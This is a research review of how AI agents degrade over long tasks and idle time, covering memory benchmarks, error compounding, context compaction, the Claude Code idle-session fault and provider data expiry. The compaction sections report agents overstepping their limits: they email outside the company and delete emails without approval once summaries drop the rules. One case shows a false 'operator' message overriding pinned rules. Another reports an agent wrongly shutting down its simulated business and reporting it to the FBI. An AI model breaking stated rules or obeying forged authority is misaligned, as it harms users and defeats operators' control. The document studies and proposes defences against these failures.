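When the whole history is in the context, the model has to find the fact itself, and newer models are much better at that. They are also better at keeping a notebook. With plain retrieval, an index chooses the passages, so a better model doesn't help if the index leaves out the passage containing the fact. The consolidating design has such a tight word limit that all three models lost most of the facts.

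The questions in AgingBench are probably easier than real requests, because each one specifies the information to look up. A user is more likely to say "draft an email to my nutritionist" and expect the agent to find the name. The memory systems tested were less accurate on requests like this from the earliest sessions onwards, so part of the loss was there before the memory had aged. Most of the failed replies still looked complete.

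### When every step has to succeed

Long tasks can fail even if the agent's memory never deteriorates. If a task has $H$ steps, each with the same chance $r$ of success, and a single error ruins the result, the chance of finishing is

$$P(H)=r^H$$

An agent that gets 99% of its steps right has a 90% chance of completing ten steps but only a 37% chance of completing 100, since $0.99^{100}\approx0.37$. The chance falls to half at 69 steps. Raising the success rate per step to 99.9%, or catching and repairing nine errors in ten, brings the chance at 100 steps back to 90%.

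In this formula, the agent is as reliable at step 90 as at step 1. A success rate that falls as tasks get longer is therefore not by itself evidence of ageing, because a newly started agent has the same decline.

*How Fast Do Agents Rot?* (Mittal, 2026) measured such curves for nine models, most of them small or from 2024, on four tasks: keeping account balances, following a variable through reassignments, applying a series of edits to a short text, and following a hidden chain by calling a tool at each link. Across 10,664 attempts, a geometric curve fitted better than a straight line or a sudden threshold in 28 of the 36 combinations of model and task.

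The results for the hidden chain show how quickly success can fall:

| Model | 2 steps | 4 steps | 8 steps | 16 steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o mini | 100% | 100% | 20% | 7% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 100% | 93% | 67% | 0% |
| Qwen2.5 72B | 100% | 100% | 87% | 13% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 100% | 100% | 67% | 27% |

These numbers do not fit a constant failure rate per step well. Qwen2.5 completed eight steps 87% of the time, so a constant rate predicts $0.87^2$, or about 76%, at 16 steps, but the actual figure was 13%. The percentages are all close to multiples of one-fifteenth, which suggests that each comes from only about 15 attempts, but chance alone is unlikely to explain a gap that large.

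Mittal's projections for longer tasks don't fit the geometric law either. The paper starts from an average reliability of 0.61 per step and projects 42% success at eight steps and 24% at a hundred. But $0.61^8$ is about 2%, and no constant per-step rate gives both projected figures. The measured curves are more useful than these forecasts.

### Does reliability fall during a task?

Mittal found that accuracy per step fell from 58% in the first third of long runs to 44% in the last third. The agent may have become worse at the task during the run, or early mistakes could have caused the drop. If the agent records a wrong balance at step 5, later balances will be wrong even if its arithmetic is as good as before. Mittal reports that agents rarely recovered after an error.

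*Beyond pass@1* (2026) found a different pattern of decline across ten models and 23,392 attempts. Average success fell from 76.3% on short tasks to 59.8% on medium ones and 50.5% on long ones, then levelled off at 52.1% on very long ones. The early drop was steeper for most models than a geometric curve predicts, but the last part was flatter.

In *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?*, Ord (2025) proposed that a constant risk of failure could explain results from METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems. METR measures a task's length by how long it takes a person, so this half-life is in human working time, not hours of service. In 2026 Ord instead concluded that the risk declines as a task goes on.

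In *Within-task hazards of AI agents*, Zhao (2026) shows why average success curves can't establish whether the risk of failure changes within a task. Suppose half the tasks have a 0.1% risk of failure per step and the other half have a 10% risk. Average success is 67% after ten steps and 45% after a hundred. The average risk per step seems to fall from about 4% over the first ten steps to 0.4% over the next ninety because the hard tasks fail early, even though the risk within each task stays the same.

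Repeated attempts at the same task provide more information. Let $S(t)$ be the share of tasks of length $t$ that an agent completes in one attempt. If the risk within each task is constant, two successes in a row at length $t$ are as likely as one success at length $2t$. More generally, in Zhao's model the chance of two successes is

$$m_2(t)=S(2^{1/k}\,t)$$

where $k=1$ means constant risk and a larger $k$ means that the risk rises during the task. For the leading models in two releases of METR's data, the median estimates put $2^{1/k}$ at about 1.3 and 1.4 instead of 2, which suggests rising risk.

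That result depends on several assumptions, including that attempts are independent and that the spread of difficulty is the same for short and long tasks. Using only the tasks in the newer release that people had been timed on, Zhao could not rule out constant risk for any of the ten leading models. Even a rising risk could mean that difficulty grows faster than the time people need, rather than that the agent gets worse as it works.

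### Shortening the context

Long runs also fill the context, so Mittal tested whether the context's length caused the decline. In the ordinary version, the agent received one instruction at a time and kept the full conversation. In the second, it received the same instructions but kept only a shortened history and a record of the current state. In the third, it received all the instructions at once.

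Each doubling of the number of steps reduced the odds of success by 36% in the ordinary version and by 50% with the shortened history. When the agent got all the instructions at once, success started lower but declined at about the same rate as in the ordinary version. Mittal concludes that the number of steps matters more than the length of the context. But the shortened version removed some of the agent's earlier work, so the extra errors could come from missing information. A shorter context that kept everything the agent needed might have done better.

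An older simulation suggests the opposite. In *Vending-Bench*, Backlund and Petersson (2025) had GPT-4o mini run a simulated vending machine with a context of 10,000, 30,000 or 60,000 tokens, and it did worse with the larger contexts. The agent could also save and search notes, which may have made a short context less harmful. With only five runs per setting and very uneven results, the comparison does not establish a best context length.

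### Running a vending machine for months

In Vending-Bench, an agent starts with 500 dollars and pays two dollars a day to operate a vending machine. It finds suppliers, orders stock by email, sets prices and tells a second agent to fill the machine. Each run lasts up to 2,000 messages and typically takes 5 to 10 hours, although the simulated business can operate for more than 200 days.

Claude 3.5 Sonnet ended with an average of $2,218 in cash and inventory, compared with $844 for the one person who tried the task. But it sold nothing in its worst run. The agent treated an order as delivered on the morning of the expected date, before the goods had arrived, and then failed to stock the machine. It declared the business closed and reported the continuing daily fee to the FBI as a crime, instead of checking again later. The worst run of OpenAI's o3-mini began with the same mistake. Later it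 wrote its tool calls as ordinary text, and nothing happened for about 1,300 messages.

A full context does not seem to explain these collapses. Sonnet's sales stopped on average 51 simulated days after its 30,000-token context filled. Across nine models, the correlation between the day the context filled and the day sales stopped was only 0.167. Nine averages are too few to rule out a connection, but the records of individual runs usually show the agent misunderstanding something and then failing to recover. Such misunderstandings have more chances to occur in a longer run.

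These models are now old, and newer simulations are more demanding. In *AutoVend* (2026), agents manage a network of machines, with a shared warehouse and a charge for each restocking visit. Four of the five agents did worse than a simple stock-control rule. MerchantBench (2026) tests agents as online sellers, with feedback arriving after different delays. A poor final result in any of these simulations could come from bad decisions on the first day, so it does not show ageing unless performance also falls during the run.

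### Deleting records by age

Some memory systems deliberately make information fade so that old records stop competing with new ones. The survey *Memory in the Age of AI Agents* (2025) distinguishes forgetting based on when a record was created, how often the agent retrieves it, and how important it is. Only the first depends purely on elapsed time.

Xu (2025), in *Memory Management and Contextual Consistency for Long-Running Low-Code Agents*, combines recency with relevance $E_i$ and a rating from the user, $U_i$:

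$$S_i=\alpha e^{-\lambda(t-t_i)}+\beta E_i+\gamma U_i$$

Here $t-t_i$ is the age of record $i$, $\lambda$ is the decay rate, and $\alpha$, $\beta$ and $\gamma$ weight each part. The system deletes a record when its score falls below a threshold, sometimes after adding its main facts to a summary.

This rule can delete information just because time has passed. If $\lambda$ is 0.01 per hour, $\alpha=\beta=0.5$, and the user's rating is ignored, a new record with a relevance of 0.4 scores 0.70. After a 63-hour weekend it scores 0.47, so with a threshold of 0.5 the next clean-up would delete it. Halden's budget could disappear this way even though it is still correct.

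A less drastic design could use the score only to rank records. At first, recency would favor the new budget over the old one. But after six weeks without use, both recency terms would be close to zero, and relevance alone would decide which budget ranked first. Storing an explicit link from the old budget to the new one would avoid this.

Designers can also measure age in use instead of hours. *Governing Evolving Memory in LLM Agents* (2026) describes a rule in which a record's weight depends on $\Delta\tau$, the time since the agent last retrieved it. In the usual Weibull form, this is

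$$w=e^{-(\Delta\tau/\eta)^\kappa}$$

where $\eta$ sets the time scale and $\kappa$ the shape of the decline. The designer can count $\Delta\tau$ in hours or in turns of conversation. A weekend without messages lowers the weight if the unit is hours but leaves it unchanged if the unit is turns.

There is little evidence that forgetting based on elapsed time helps on its own. Xu reports that an agent completed 92.5% of simulated project-planning tasks with a new memory system that includes this kind of forgetting, compared with 81.4% with ordinary retrieval. But the system also summarised old records and used simulated user feedback, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of forgetting. The paper also includes a graph of other agents getting worse over 500 turns, but according to its appendix, a short program generated the graph from an assumed rate of decline rather than measurements.

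*FadeMem* (2026) reports 45% less storage and better retrieval on three benchmarks. It likewise combines time with relevance, access frequency, merging and conflict resolution. *Selective Forgetting* (2026) removes obsolete or little-used records from a network of linked memories, and describes forgetting as a recent addition to agent memory. A useful test would switch only the time term on and off in such a system.

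### Sessions and calendar time

Most of these benchmarks count sessions or steps, so they measure the effects of use and accumulated records. AgingBench dates every session but runs the sessions one after another. Lengthening the timeline from 50 sessions to 200 adds conversations but no idle time. The results do not show what a longer gap between the same sessions would do.

*From Recall to Forgetting* (2026) found that MemoryOS's score fell from 51.84 with weekly histories to 25.05 with quarterly ones, while Mem0's fell from 40.42 to 19.90. This benchmark doesn't isolate the effect of elapsed time, because the longer histories also contained more interactions and more changes to remembered facts, either of which could explain the decline.

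Yaman Kayadibi's *Redundancy-as-Masking* (2025) separated the effects of elapsed time and lost context more clearly. Over 25 real days, Kayadibi asked ChatGPT for the day of the week and the number of the current experiment. In a continuous conversation, it answered both correctly. When each session began on a new page, it still gave the right day but lost track of the experiment number. Days passed in both cases, so the missing context probably caused the error. The study covered one model and two simple questions.

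Field records, one of which covers eight months, include real waiting, but other things also change while an agent is in service. To isolate the effect of waiting, an experimenter could give two copies of an agent the same sessions and dates, run one copy in a day and the other over six months, and ask both the same questions at the end.

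## Experiments on safety rules that drop out of an agent's context

An agent that loses a safety rule can still finish its task, and the result may look fine, so the error can be harder to notice than the wrong figure an agent gives when it loses a client's budget.

*Governance Decay* (Chen, 2026) measures how often an agent breaks a rule after a summary of its conversation omits that rule. The paper starts from a case like the following. A company's assistant reads early in a conversation that it must never email anyone outside the company. When an employee asks it to forward a draft contract to an outside lawyer, it refuses and sends the draft to a colleague instead. The conversation grows long, so the harness replaces it with a summary that includes the contract's open clauses and the lawyer's need for a copy but omits the ban. The employee repeats the request, and the assistant sends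 the contract to the lawyer.

### Which rules compaction can remove

A harness usually sends the system message unchanged with every request and compacts only the conversation that follows it. A rule in the system message therefore reaches the model however often the harness compacts the conversation. A rule that a user types, or that the agent reads from a memory entry or a tool result, is part of the conversation and survives only if the summary repeats it. Compaction changes only the text, so it can't remove a norm that training built into the weights.

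Chen gave three models the same rules through different channels and then compacted the history. Compaction did not raise the violation rate when the rule was in the system message. It raised the rate by 50 percentage points when the rule was a user's instruction, 45 when it was a memory entry and 33 when it was a tool result.

As in the weekend example, idle time matters because a harness may rebuild a resumed session from a summary that omits the email ban, and some harnesses write that summary in response to the pause. None of the experiments in this section included a pause, so the link to idle time is an inference from how harnesses work.

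### The Governance Decay experiment

Chen's benchmark, ConstraintRot, has nine tasks. Each gives the agent a rule, then a long stretch of harmless work, then a request that would break the rule. Five of the rules are specific to an organisation, such as the email ban or a $100 limit on purchases. The other four are general safety norms, such as not disclosing a customer's social security number. A program checks the agent's final tool call, for example by looking for a recipient outside the company's domain.

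Seven models attempted each task three times in each of seven conditions, for a total of 1,323 episodes. The table shows the violation rates in three of those conditions.

| Model | No rule given | Rule in view | After one compaction |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 37% | 0% | 59% |
| Kimi-K2.5 | 48% | 0% | 59% |
| GPT-5.4-mini | 56% | 0% | 41% |
| Qwen3.6-27B | 48% | 0% | 30% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 33% | 0% | 19% |
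| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 63% | 0% | 4% |
| GLM-5.1 | 44% | 0% | 0% |
| All seven | 47% | 0% | 30% |

Even with no rule, the models took the forbidden action only about half the time, so 30% is closer to a complete loss of the rules than it looks. Two models took the forbidden action more often after compaction than with no rule, and Chen suggests that compacting a rule can therefore be worse than never stating it. But each percentage comes from 27 attempts, and the larger of the two gaps is six attempts, which could be chance.

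### Separating deletion from length

Chen used GLM-5.1 to test whether the length of the history might have caused the violations, since compacted conversations are usually long. The model never broke the rule when it was in the context, even in an uncompacted context of 5,900 tokens. When given a summary that omitted the rule, the model broke it in 60% of runs. When the rule was added back to the same summary, the model never broke it.

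The main experiment shows a similar split. Another language model judged whether each shortened context still contained the rule. Agents broke the rule in none of the 90 episodes where it survived and in 38% of the 315 where it did not. In some of these episodes, Chen had planted text to crowd the rule out or get it omitted. In 81 episodes of ordinary compaction, which several models judged by majority vote, the violation rates were 0% and 40%.

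Chen also had one model write the summary and another act on it. The table gives violation rates on the five organisation-specific tasks, with 15 runs per cell.

| Model that wrote the summary | DeepSeek acting | GLM acting | Claude acting |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | 93% | 53% | 33% |
| GLM | 13% | 7% | 7% |
| Claude | 60% | 53% | 47% |

GLM seemed safe in the main experiment because its summaries usually kept the rule. When it acted on DeepSeek's summaries, it broke the rule in about half of the runs. The model that acts on the summary also matters, since Claude broke far fewer rules than DeepSeek when both used DeepSeek's summaries. An operator who switches to a cheaper model just to write summaries could therefore change how well the agent follows its rules.

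### Organisation-specific rules and general norms

Compaction raised violations by 50 points on the organisation-specific rules and by 6 on the general norms. The largest increases were for a rule to write emails only in English (67 points) and the email ban (62 points). Disclosing a social security number and switching off security logs did not become more common.

Models learn in safety training to refuse some harmful requests regardless of context, but that training can't cover a rule specific to one company, such as a ban on emailing outside lawyers. A safety test limited to generally harmful actions could therefore miss most of the failures that occur when rules drop out of context.

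### How far the result carries

Chen deliberately used very short summaries. In a separate test, cutting the word limit from 300 to 15 reduced the share of rules that survived from 88% to 23% and raised violations from 7% to 28%. Only 22% of the rules survived in the 81 re-judged episodes, so the headline violation rate of 30% probably describes summaries near the short end of that range. With repeated compaction, however, violations rose well above that rate, reaching 78% after four rounds.

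Each request included all the information the agent needed, and the agent had to reply with a single tool call. This makes scoring reliable but gives the agent little chance to ask a question or look up the company's policy. The paper has a single author and covers only nine tasks. A larger run with five of the models found an increase of 37 points (95% interval: 31 to 43), but it repeated the same tasks, so it can't show how other rules would fare.

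Independent work supports the main finding. Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Lost in Context Compaction*, asked an agent to suggest emails for deletion and told it not to act until the user said so. Before compaction, the agent deleted nothing in any of the 100 sessions. After compaction, the user sent a neutral message such as "continue", and the agent deleted emails in 30 sessions. The summary had omitted the instruction in 75 sessions, and the agent deleted emails in 28 of those, a violation rate of 37%. This is close to Chen's 38%, although the tasks and models were different.

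Restating the instruction after compaction reduced the number of sessions with deletions to 13. In one session that Wang and colleagues describe in detail, the summary had also changed the task from suggesting deletions to making them. Restoring a rule may therefore not be enough if the summary has distorted the task.

How many rules survive depends heavily on the setting. In a wider test, Wang and colleagues inserted 15 instructions into histories that were mostly about 100,000 tokens long, and the summaries kept 17% of the instructions on average. Many of those histories were artificial. The chat histories joined an average of 128 separate conversations, so a summariser could reasonably treat an instruction from the first as no longer relevant. But retention was also low in research sessions that had not been joined together.

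*Benchmarks Are Surprisingly Compaction-Friendly* (Salle, Bhatnagar and colleagues, 2026) examined 44 real coding sessions and found that 81% of users' instructions survived the next compaction. The summaries lost 6% of instructions about what to build, 36% about how to work, and 37% about what to leave alone.

They also ran newer models on long programming tasks with three rules: don't copy the original program, don't use the internet and write an original version. On average, the first summary omitted about one rule and the tenth about two, although the summary prompt explicitly asked for constraints. Claude Opus 4.6 omitted an average of 0.5 rules per summary, and GPT-5.3-Codex omitted 2.7. Some agents broke the rules, but they started before the first compaction, so the omissions can't explain why they started. *The Compaction Cliff in Long-Running AI Agent Memory* (2026) also reports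 that rules disappear over successive compactions in every family of language models tested.

An ordinary performance test might not reveal these losses. In the study by Salle and colleagues, Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4 scored about the same whether compaction happened often or rarely. The agents could recover their progress by rereading their files, but the rules existed only in the conversation.

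### Pinning rules

Pinning keeps rules in a separate list that the harness never compacts. After each compaction, the harness adds the exact wording back to the context and checks that the rules are still there. In Chen's main experiment, this reduced violations to 0% for all seven models. The pinned text took up about 47 tokens, less than 0.5% of a 10,000-token history. Pinning did not make the agents overcautious. They completed 99% of 84 permitted requests, such as emailing a colleague, compared with 90% when the rule was only in the conversation.

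The harness has to recognise a rule before it can pin it, and Chen notes that pinning can't protect a rule that nobody stated in words. Wang and colleagues tested recognition by having a small language model read each user message and copy any lasting instructions into a list, which captured 90–95% of them. The model would miss a rule that arrived in a memory entry or a tool result, because it reads only user messages.

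Pinning also failed when a recent message claimed to come from the operator and to replace the pinned rules. Violations rose from 0% to 17%, and labelling the rules as impossible to override in conversation only reduced this to 10%. A real policy change could arrive in the same form, and the model can't reliably tell it from a false one. Chen concludes that operators need a way outside the conversation to change the rules.

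### Rules that weaken while still in the context

An agent can also stop following a rule that nobody has deleted. In *Omission Constraints Decay While Commission Constraints Persist in Long-Context LLM Agents*, Gamage (2026) had models read a file with eight formatting rules at the start of a debugging session and later asked them for a long report. Three rules required something, such as an incident number in every reply, and five prohibited something, such as bullet points. The table shows how often four models followed three of the eight rules when asked for the report at turn 5 or turn 25.

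| Model | No bullet points: turn 5 / 25 | Include incident number: turn 5 / 25 | End with a fixed tag: turn 5 / 25 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral Large 3 | 73% / 20% | 100% / 100% | 100% / 100% |
| Qwen 3.5 | 60% / 10% | 100% / 100% | 47% / 33% |
| Nemotron 120B | 77% / 63% | 37% / 100% | 43% / 87% |
| Gemma 4 31B | 100% / 100% | 100% / 100% | 100% / 100% |

Gamage's results support a narrower claim than the paper's conclusion that prohibitions decay while requirements persist. The ban on bullet points weakened in three of the four models, but the other four prohibitions mostly held, except for the ban on code blocks in Mistral's replies. Qwen often broke one of the requirements from the start, and Gemma followed every rule in the table.

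Gamage attributes the failures to the model giving the rules less attention as text accumulates. Imitation could also contribute, because every reply with an incident number or a forbidden bullet point gives the model an example to copy. Length in tokens predicted failures better than the number of turns did. Gamage recommends restating the rules every few turns but reports no test of this.

These sessions reached about 35,000 tokens, compared with 5,900 in Chen's check for the effect of length, so that check doesn't rule out a similar weakening in longer conversations. All of Gamage's rules concern formatting, so it is unknown whether a ban on outside emails would weaken like a ban on bullet points.

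### Losses while the harness assembles the context

Even without a summary, the harness has to choose which messages to include in the next request. In *Ghost in the Context*, Santos-Grueiro (2026) replayed recorded sessions from two agent frameworks, AutoGen and OpenHands, and varied how much text there was relative to the available space. A rule in the protected system area always survived. With one of OpenHands' methods, a rule stored as ordinary history always survived when the history took up three-quarters of the space or less, but was always lost when the history filled it. The fullest of the original sessions used only about 11% of the space, so the replay doesn't show how often such losses happen in practice.

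Losing the rule also did not make the agents misbehave. No agent proposed a forbidden action in 90 test runs with five models, including 20 runs in which the rule was missing or damaged. If the risk of a violation in each of those 20 runs had been 38%, as in Chen's experiment, the chance of seeing none would be less than 1 in 10,000. The tasks or models must therefore have differed in a way that affected the result. One likely reason is that the agents' tool descriptions still hinted at what was forbidden. Santos-Grueiro says a stronger test would need tasks in which removing the rule is known to change what models do.

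The replays also showed a weakness in simple pinning. When the pinned rules did not all fit, the harness left some out and carried on in 25 of 48 cases. Santos-Grueiro recommends checking beforehand that every applicable rule fits, and stopping if one doesn't. Santos-Grueiro also recommends enforcing rules in ordinary code when the agent acts. For example, a program that checks the recipient's address before an email goes out would enforce the ban even if the model had lost it. This works only for rules precise enough for a program to check.

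## Field records and incident reports from deployed systems

In March 2026, a fault in Claude Code began removing text from conversations when the user had been away for more than an hour. It is one of the clearest public cases of idle time making a deployed assistant worse, though the model's weights did not change.

### The Claude Code idle-session fault

Claude models write out their reasoning as they work, and Claude Code normally keeps it in the conversation so the model can later see why it edited a file or ran a command. Once the prompt cache has expired, this extra text makes the next request more expensive.

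InfoQ's *Anthropic Traces Six Weeks of Claude Code Quality Complaints* relays an extreme example from Boris Cherny of the Claude Code team. If a 900,000-token conversation sits idle for an hour, the next message can use a significant share of a subscriber's usage limit. At Anthropic's API prices for Opus 4.6, one of the affected models, reading that much text costs $0.45 from the cache and at least $4.50 without it.

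On March 26, Anthropic released a change meant to make it faster and cheaper to resume sessions that had been idle for over an hour. When a user returned, the harness would clear the older reasoning from the request once, then include the full reasoning history again in later requests. The cache had already expired when the user returned, so changing the text would not waste it.

Because of a bug, the harness kept clearing earlier reasoning. Once a session had passed the one-hour mark, every later request from that running copy of the program made the API keep only the latest block of reasoning. If a developer came back from lunch and exchanged twenty messages with the assistant, the intended design would have kept the reasoning from the whole afternoon, but the faulty version kept only one block. If she sent a message while the model was using a tool, the harness treated it as a new turn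 and also dropped the reasoning behind the current step.

As the model kept working, it had less and less record of why it had chosen its approach. Users reported forgetfulness, repetition and odd tool choices. Each deletion also changed the text that the cache had to match, so later requests missed the cache. Anthropic believes this is why some users reached their usage limits sooner than expected.

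Idle time triggered this fault, but the damage grew with use. A 61-minute break had the same effect as a 63-hour weekend, and a developer who never paused for an hour never encountered the fault.

### Why reviews and tests missed it

Several human and automated code reviews, unit tests, end-to-end tests and use by Anthropic's staff did not catch the fault in the change. The fault appeared only in sessions that had gone idle, so a test that opened a new session and finished within the hour could not trigger it. Two unrelated experiments also made the fault hard to reproduce. One ran only on Anthropic's internal servers. The other changed how the program displayed reasoning, which suppressed the fault in most command-line sessions.

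Anthropic took more than a week to find and confirm the cause, and released the fix on April 10 in version 2.1.101. It later ran its automated code reviewer on the original change. With access to the related code, the reviewer found the bug when it used Opus 4.7 but not when it used Opus 4.6.

A test for this kind of fault could simulate the idle hour by moving the program's clock forward 61 minutes, then send three messages and check whether the third request still contains the reasoning from the first.

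Even without the bug, the design would have removed information because a user was away. Anthropic gave waiting time and the user's costs as reasons, while a commenter quoted by InfoQ suspected that the company mainly wanted to spend less on idle sessions. According to Anthropic, Claude Code may still compact (summarize) a long conversation that a user leaves idle while the one-hour cache applies. Writing the summary is much cheaper before the cache expires, which is presumably why the program doesn't wait for the user to return. The conversation could therefore lose an early instruction during a lunch break, before the context is full. Users can turn this off in version 2.1.290 or later.

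### Two unrelated changes in the same weeks

Anthropic's report also covers two changes that had nothing to do with idle time.

| Change | In force in 2026 | Sessions affected |
|---|---|---|
| Default reasoning effort lowered from high to medium | March 4 to April 7 | Those using the default |
| Older reasoning cleared on every turn | March 26 to April 10 | Those idle for over an hour |
| Instruction to keep replies very short | April 16 to April 20 | Those given the new system prompt |

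Anthropic lowered the reasoning effort because long periods of thinking made the program appear frozen. It added the length limit to the prompt to make Opus 4.7 less wordy, after several weeks of testing had shown no harm. Broader tests later showed that the limit lowered scores by 3% on one evaluation for both Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.7.

A user who noticed worse results on March 30 could have been affected by the lower effort setting, the idle-session fault or both. Comparing a new session with a resumed one on the same day, rather than comparing March with February, would have helped separate the two causes, because only the resumed session could have the idle fault.

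InfoQ reports that the changes did not affect the model's weights. It also describes Stella Laurenzo's audit of 6,852 session files containing 234,760 tool calls, which found that Claude had become more likely to edit code before investigating it and that it reasoned less deeply. Both findings support the users' complaints. But a lower effort setting could produce the same pattern as lost reasoning, so the overall decline does not show how much of the harm came from idle sessions.

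### From one incident to a failure rate

An incident report can establish that a mechanism occurs in real service. In this case, the company traced the symptoms to a specific piece of code and corrected it. The report does not show how often the mechanism harmed anyone.

Anthropic calls idle sessions a "corner case", but they were routine for Willison. On April 24, he had 11 open sessions of the kind he leaves idle for an hour or more, and he estimated that he spent more time in such sessions than in new ones. He is an unusually heavy user, so his habits don't show how often typical users leave sessions idle either.

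To calculate a rate, we would need to know how many sessions went idle for over an hour, in how many of those the fault was active, and how many users then got a worse result. Anthropic has not published these numbers, and plausible guesses give very different answers. The fault would have affected 4% of sessions if 20% went idle and the display change suppressed it in 80% of those, but 30% of sessions if 60% went idle and the change suppressed it in half.

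Published incidents are also a selective sample. Companies are more likely to investigate a fault that produces many complaints than one that makes replies slightly worse, and they don't have to publish what they find.

### What providers delete while a user is away

Providers also delete stored data on purpose, on schedules they announce in advance. The periods below come from documentation current in late 2026, including OpenAI's storage rules, its guide to prompt caching, its *Code Interpreter* and Anthropic's *Code execution tool*. The last two describe containers, which are isolated virtual computers where a model can run code and save files. A file index, also called a vector store, is a searchable version of a user's uploaded documents. The rule for indexes attached to a conversation on Azure AI Foundry comes from an accepted answer on Microsoft Q&A (2026).

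| What the provider keeps | When it expires | What a returning user loses |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic prompt cache | 5 minutes or 1 hour after last use | Speed and a lower price |
| OpenAI prompt cache, GPT-5.6 and later | After at least 30 minutes, or at least 12 hours for a higher fee | Speed and a lower price |
| OpenAI prompt cache, older models | Usually after 5 to 10 idle minutes, or within 24 hours with extended storage | Speed and a lower price |
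| OpenAI code container | 20 minutes after last use | All files and any variables in memory |
| Anthropic code container | 30 days after creation | All files and any variables in memory |
| Azure file index attached to a conversation | 7 days after last activity | The ability to continue that conversation |
| OpenAI stored response | After 30 days by default | The ability to continue from it without resending the text |
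| OpenAI conversation object | When someone deletes it | Nothing until then |

Anthropic states that its responses are identical with or without the prompt cache. Microsoft always removes its standard caches within an hour of last use.

Suppose a model spends the morning cleaning a spreadsheet in an OpenAI container, and the user then goes to lunch for an hour. When she returns, the container and the cleaned file are gone, and OpenAI says nobody can recover the file. The conversation may still contain the model's statement that it saved the file. If the application requests that container by name, the request fails, so the user learns about the loss. In automatic mode, the tool creates a new container when it has no active one to reuse, so the model would presumably discover the loss only when it looked for the file.

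Anthropic's containers handle short idle periods better. After about five idle minutes, the system saves the container's state, and a later request can restore it. The 30-day limit runs from creation, even if the container is used every day. Each response gives a shorter, rolling expiry time that does not reflect this limit, so an application that relied on that time could discard a container with weeks left.

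After a ten-day holiday, a user of Azure AI Foundry may be unable to continue an old conversation because its file index has expired. On OpenAI's platform, indexes last until someone deletes them, but developers can set them to expire 1 to 365 days after last activity, so two applications on that platform can handle the same absence differently.

OpenAI's stored responses normally expire after 30 days, so they too would be gone after six weeks. According to OpenAI, items that a developer has attached to a conversation object are exempt from this limit. A developer who keeps a separate copy of the text can also send it again. Some customers choose shorter storage for privacy. With the Zero Data Retention setting, OpenAI does not store responses for later use, so customers have only their own records.

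### Retired models and interfaces

A model may have been retired by the time a user returns. By late 2026, Anthropic listed Opus 4, Opus 4.1, Sonnet 4 and Haiku 3.5 as retired, although some remained available through Amazon's or Google's cloud services. An application built on a retired model has to move to another model or another provider.

Moving to another model replaces all the weights at once. The same prompt may then produce longer replies or different tool calls, as Anthropic found when it prepared Claude Code for the wordier Opus 4.7. In simulated deployments, switching models sometimes also destroyed facts in the memory store.

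Providers also retire the interfaces that applications use to reach a model. OpenAI's *Assistants Code Interpreter* gives August 26, 2026 as the shutdown date for the Assistants API, and OpenAI's Videos API closed on September 24. Before that date, users had 48 hours to download a generated video. OpenAI kept the videos for 30 days to monitor abuse, but it warns that this does not guarantee access after the shutdown. Similarly, a policy of keeping data "until deleted" is little help to users if the interface for reading the data closes first.

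These dates are the same for everyone, however much they use the service. A customer who sends requests every day will probably notice the announcement and have time to adapt, but someone who returns to an unattended application after a year may find several of its parts missing.

### Two months of logs from one project's memory

*Memory as Infrastructure* (Helwig, 2026) counts the operations that worked as well as the failures, whereas most incident reports count only failures. The paper describes SIx Harness, a memory system that supports one long programming project in Claude Code. The project began in January 2026 and had about 633,000 lines of code by the end of August. Its memory included 19,065 searchable passages and 389 curated files.

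The record covers eight months, but continuous logging began only on July 2. From then until August 30, the system logged 78,933 runs of its hooks, of which 85 failed, about one in 930. Hooks are small programs that Claude Code starts at fixed points, such as when a session begins or a message arrives.

| Cause of failure | Dates | Failures |
|---|---|---|
| Text in an encoding that Windows rejected | July 2 | 20 |
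| Database search faults and programs competing for the database | July 2–6 | 34 |
| Errors while saving material from a session | July 7–20 | 17 |
| Invisible control characters that broke searches | July 8 to August 10 | 14 |

All but one of the failures came in the first three weeks. The system became more reliable as Helwig found and fixed its early bugs, which is the opposite of ageing. Four of the failures stopped for no known reason, and Helwig counts those as luck.

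The system had no failures in the final period, August 19 to 28, but this is limited evidence that the failure rate had fallen. The system made only 2,121 runs in those days, about a sixth of its usual daily rate. If failures were independent and still occurred at the two-month average rate, there would have been a 10% chance of seeing none.

Each hook writes a row, called a "heartbeat", to a log before it does its work. If the hook crashes, the log records a failure, and if it stops running altogether, the expected row is missing. At the start of each session, a health check runs eleven tests, which include looking for missing rows. The tests also check whether recent documents have reached the search index, whether the memory files are intact and whether the text loaded at the start has stopped changing from one session to the next. Another test sends a real request to the server that computes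 embeddings for searches. Fixed rules, rather than a language model, decide every result.

These checks run only when somebody starts a new session, so a fault that develops during idle time can stay hidden until then, as it can in standby equipment between tests. Helwig reports roughly one degraded component for each idle gap of several days. The ten days of detailed logging included one such gap, and the alerts in that period concerned an embedding server that had to reload its model, an outdated map of the code, and new material that had not reached the index. Somebody could correct each of these before relying on the memory.

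Helwig also traces three incidents from the logs to their causes.

- One hook took 11.3 seconds when its limit was 3. It was first trying a network address at which the embedding server did not listen, and mismatched settings made the server reload its model twice per run. Fixing both cut the time to 1.6 seconds. None of the system's 580 offline tests could have found the problem, because they never contacted a live server.
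- A backup embedding model produced lists of 768 numbers for an index that required 1,024, so it could never work. It still took about 18 seconds to load whenever the main model was slow to start. In one case, the memory search finished after 8.1 seconds, too late for the harness to use the result. The health check now compares the two sizes in advance.
- Two of the three memory reminders that appeared during real use in the ten-day window went to automatic messages, such as a notice that a background task had finished. The reminders were on topic but nobody was making a decision at that point. The harness now skips such messages.

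In the second incident, the setting had been wrong all along. Idle time could make the fault visible, because a server that has unloaded its model starts slowly, and keeping the server busy would have hidden it.

The failure rate of one in 930 is weak evidence of how often the assistant remembered correctly, because the log counts only hooks that failed to run properly. A hook can run properly and still return an outdated fact, or the model can fail to use a correct one. Early in the project, before these logs began, the assistant proposed in three consecutive sessions to build a component that already existed, although the component's design documents were in the context each time.

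Helwig claims that none of the 85 failures was silent, but the log contains only the failures it recorded. Helwig acknowledges that the log would not record a crash before its first row was written or a failure of the log itself, and that a hook that dies during a session goes unreported until the next session starts.

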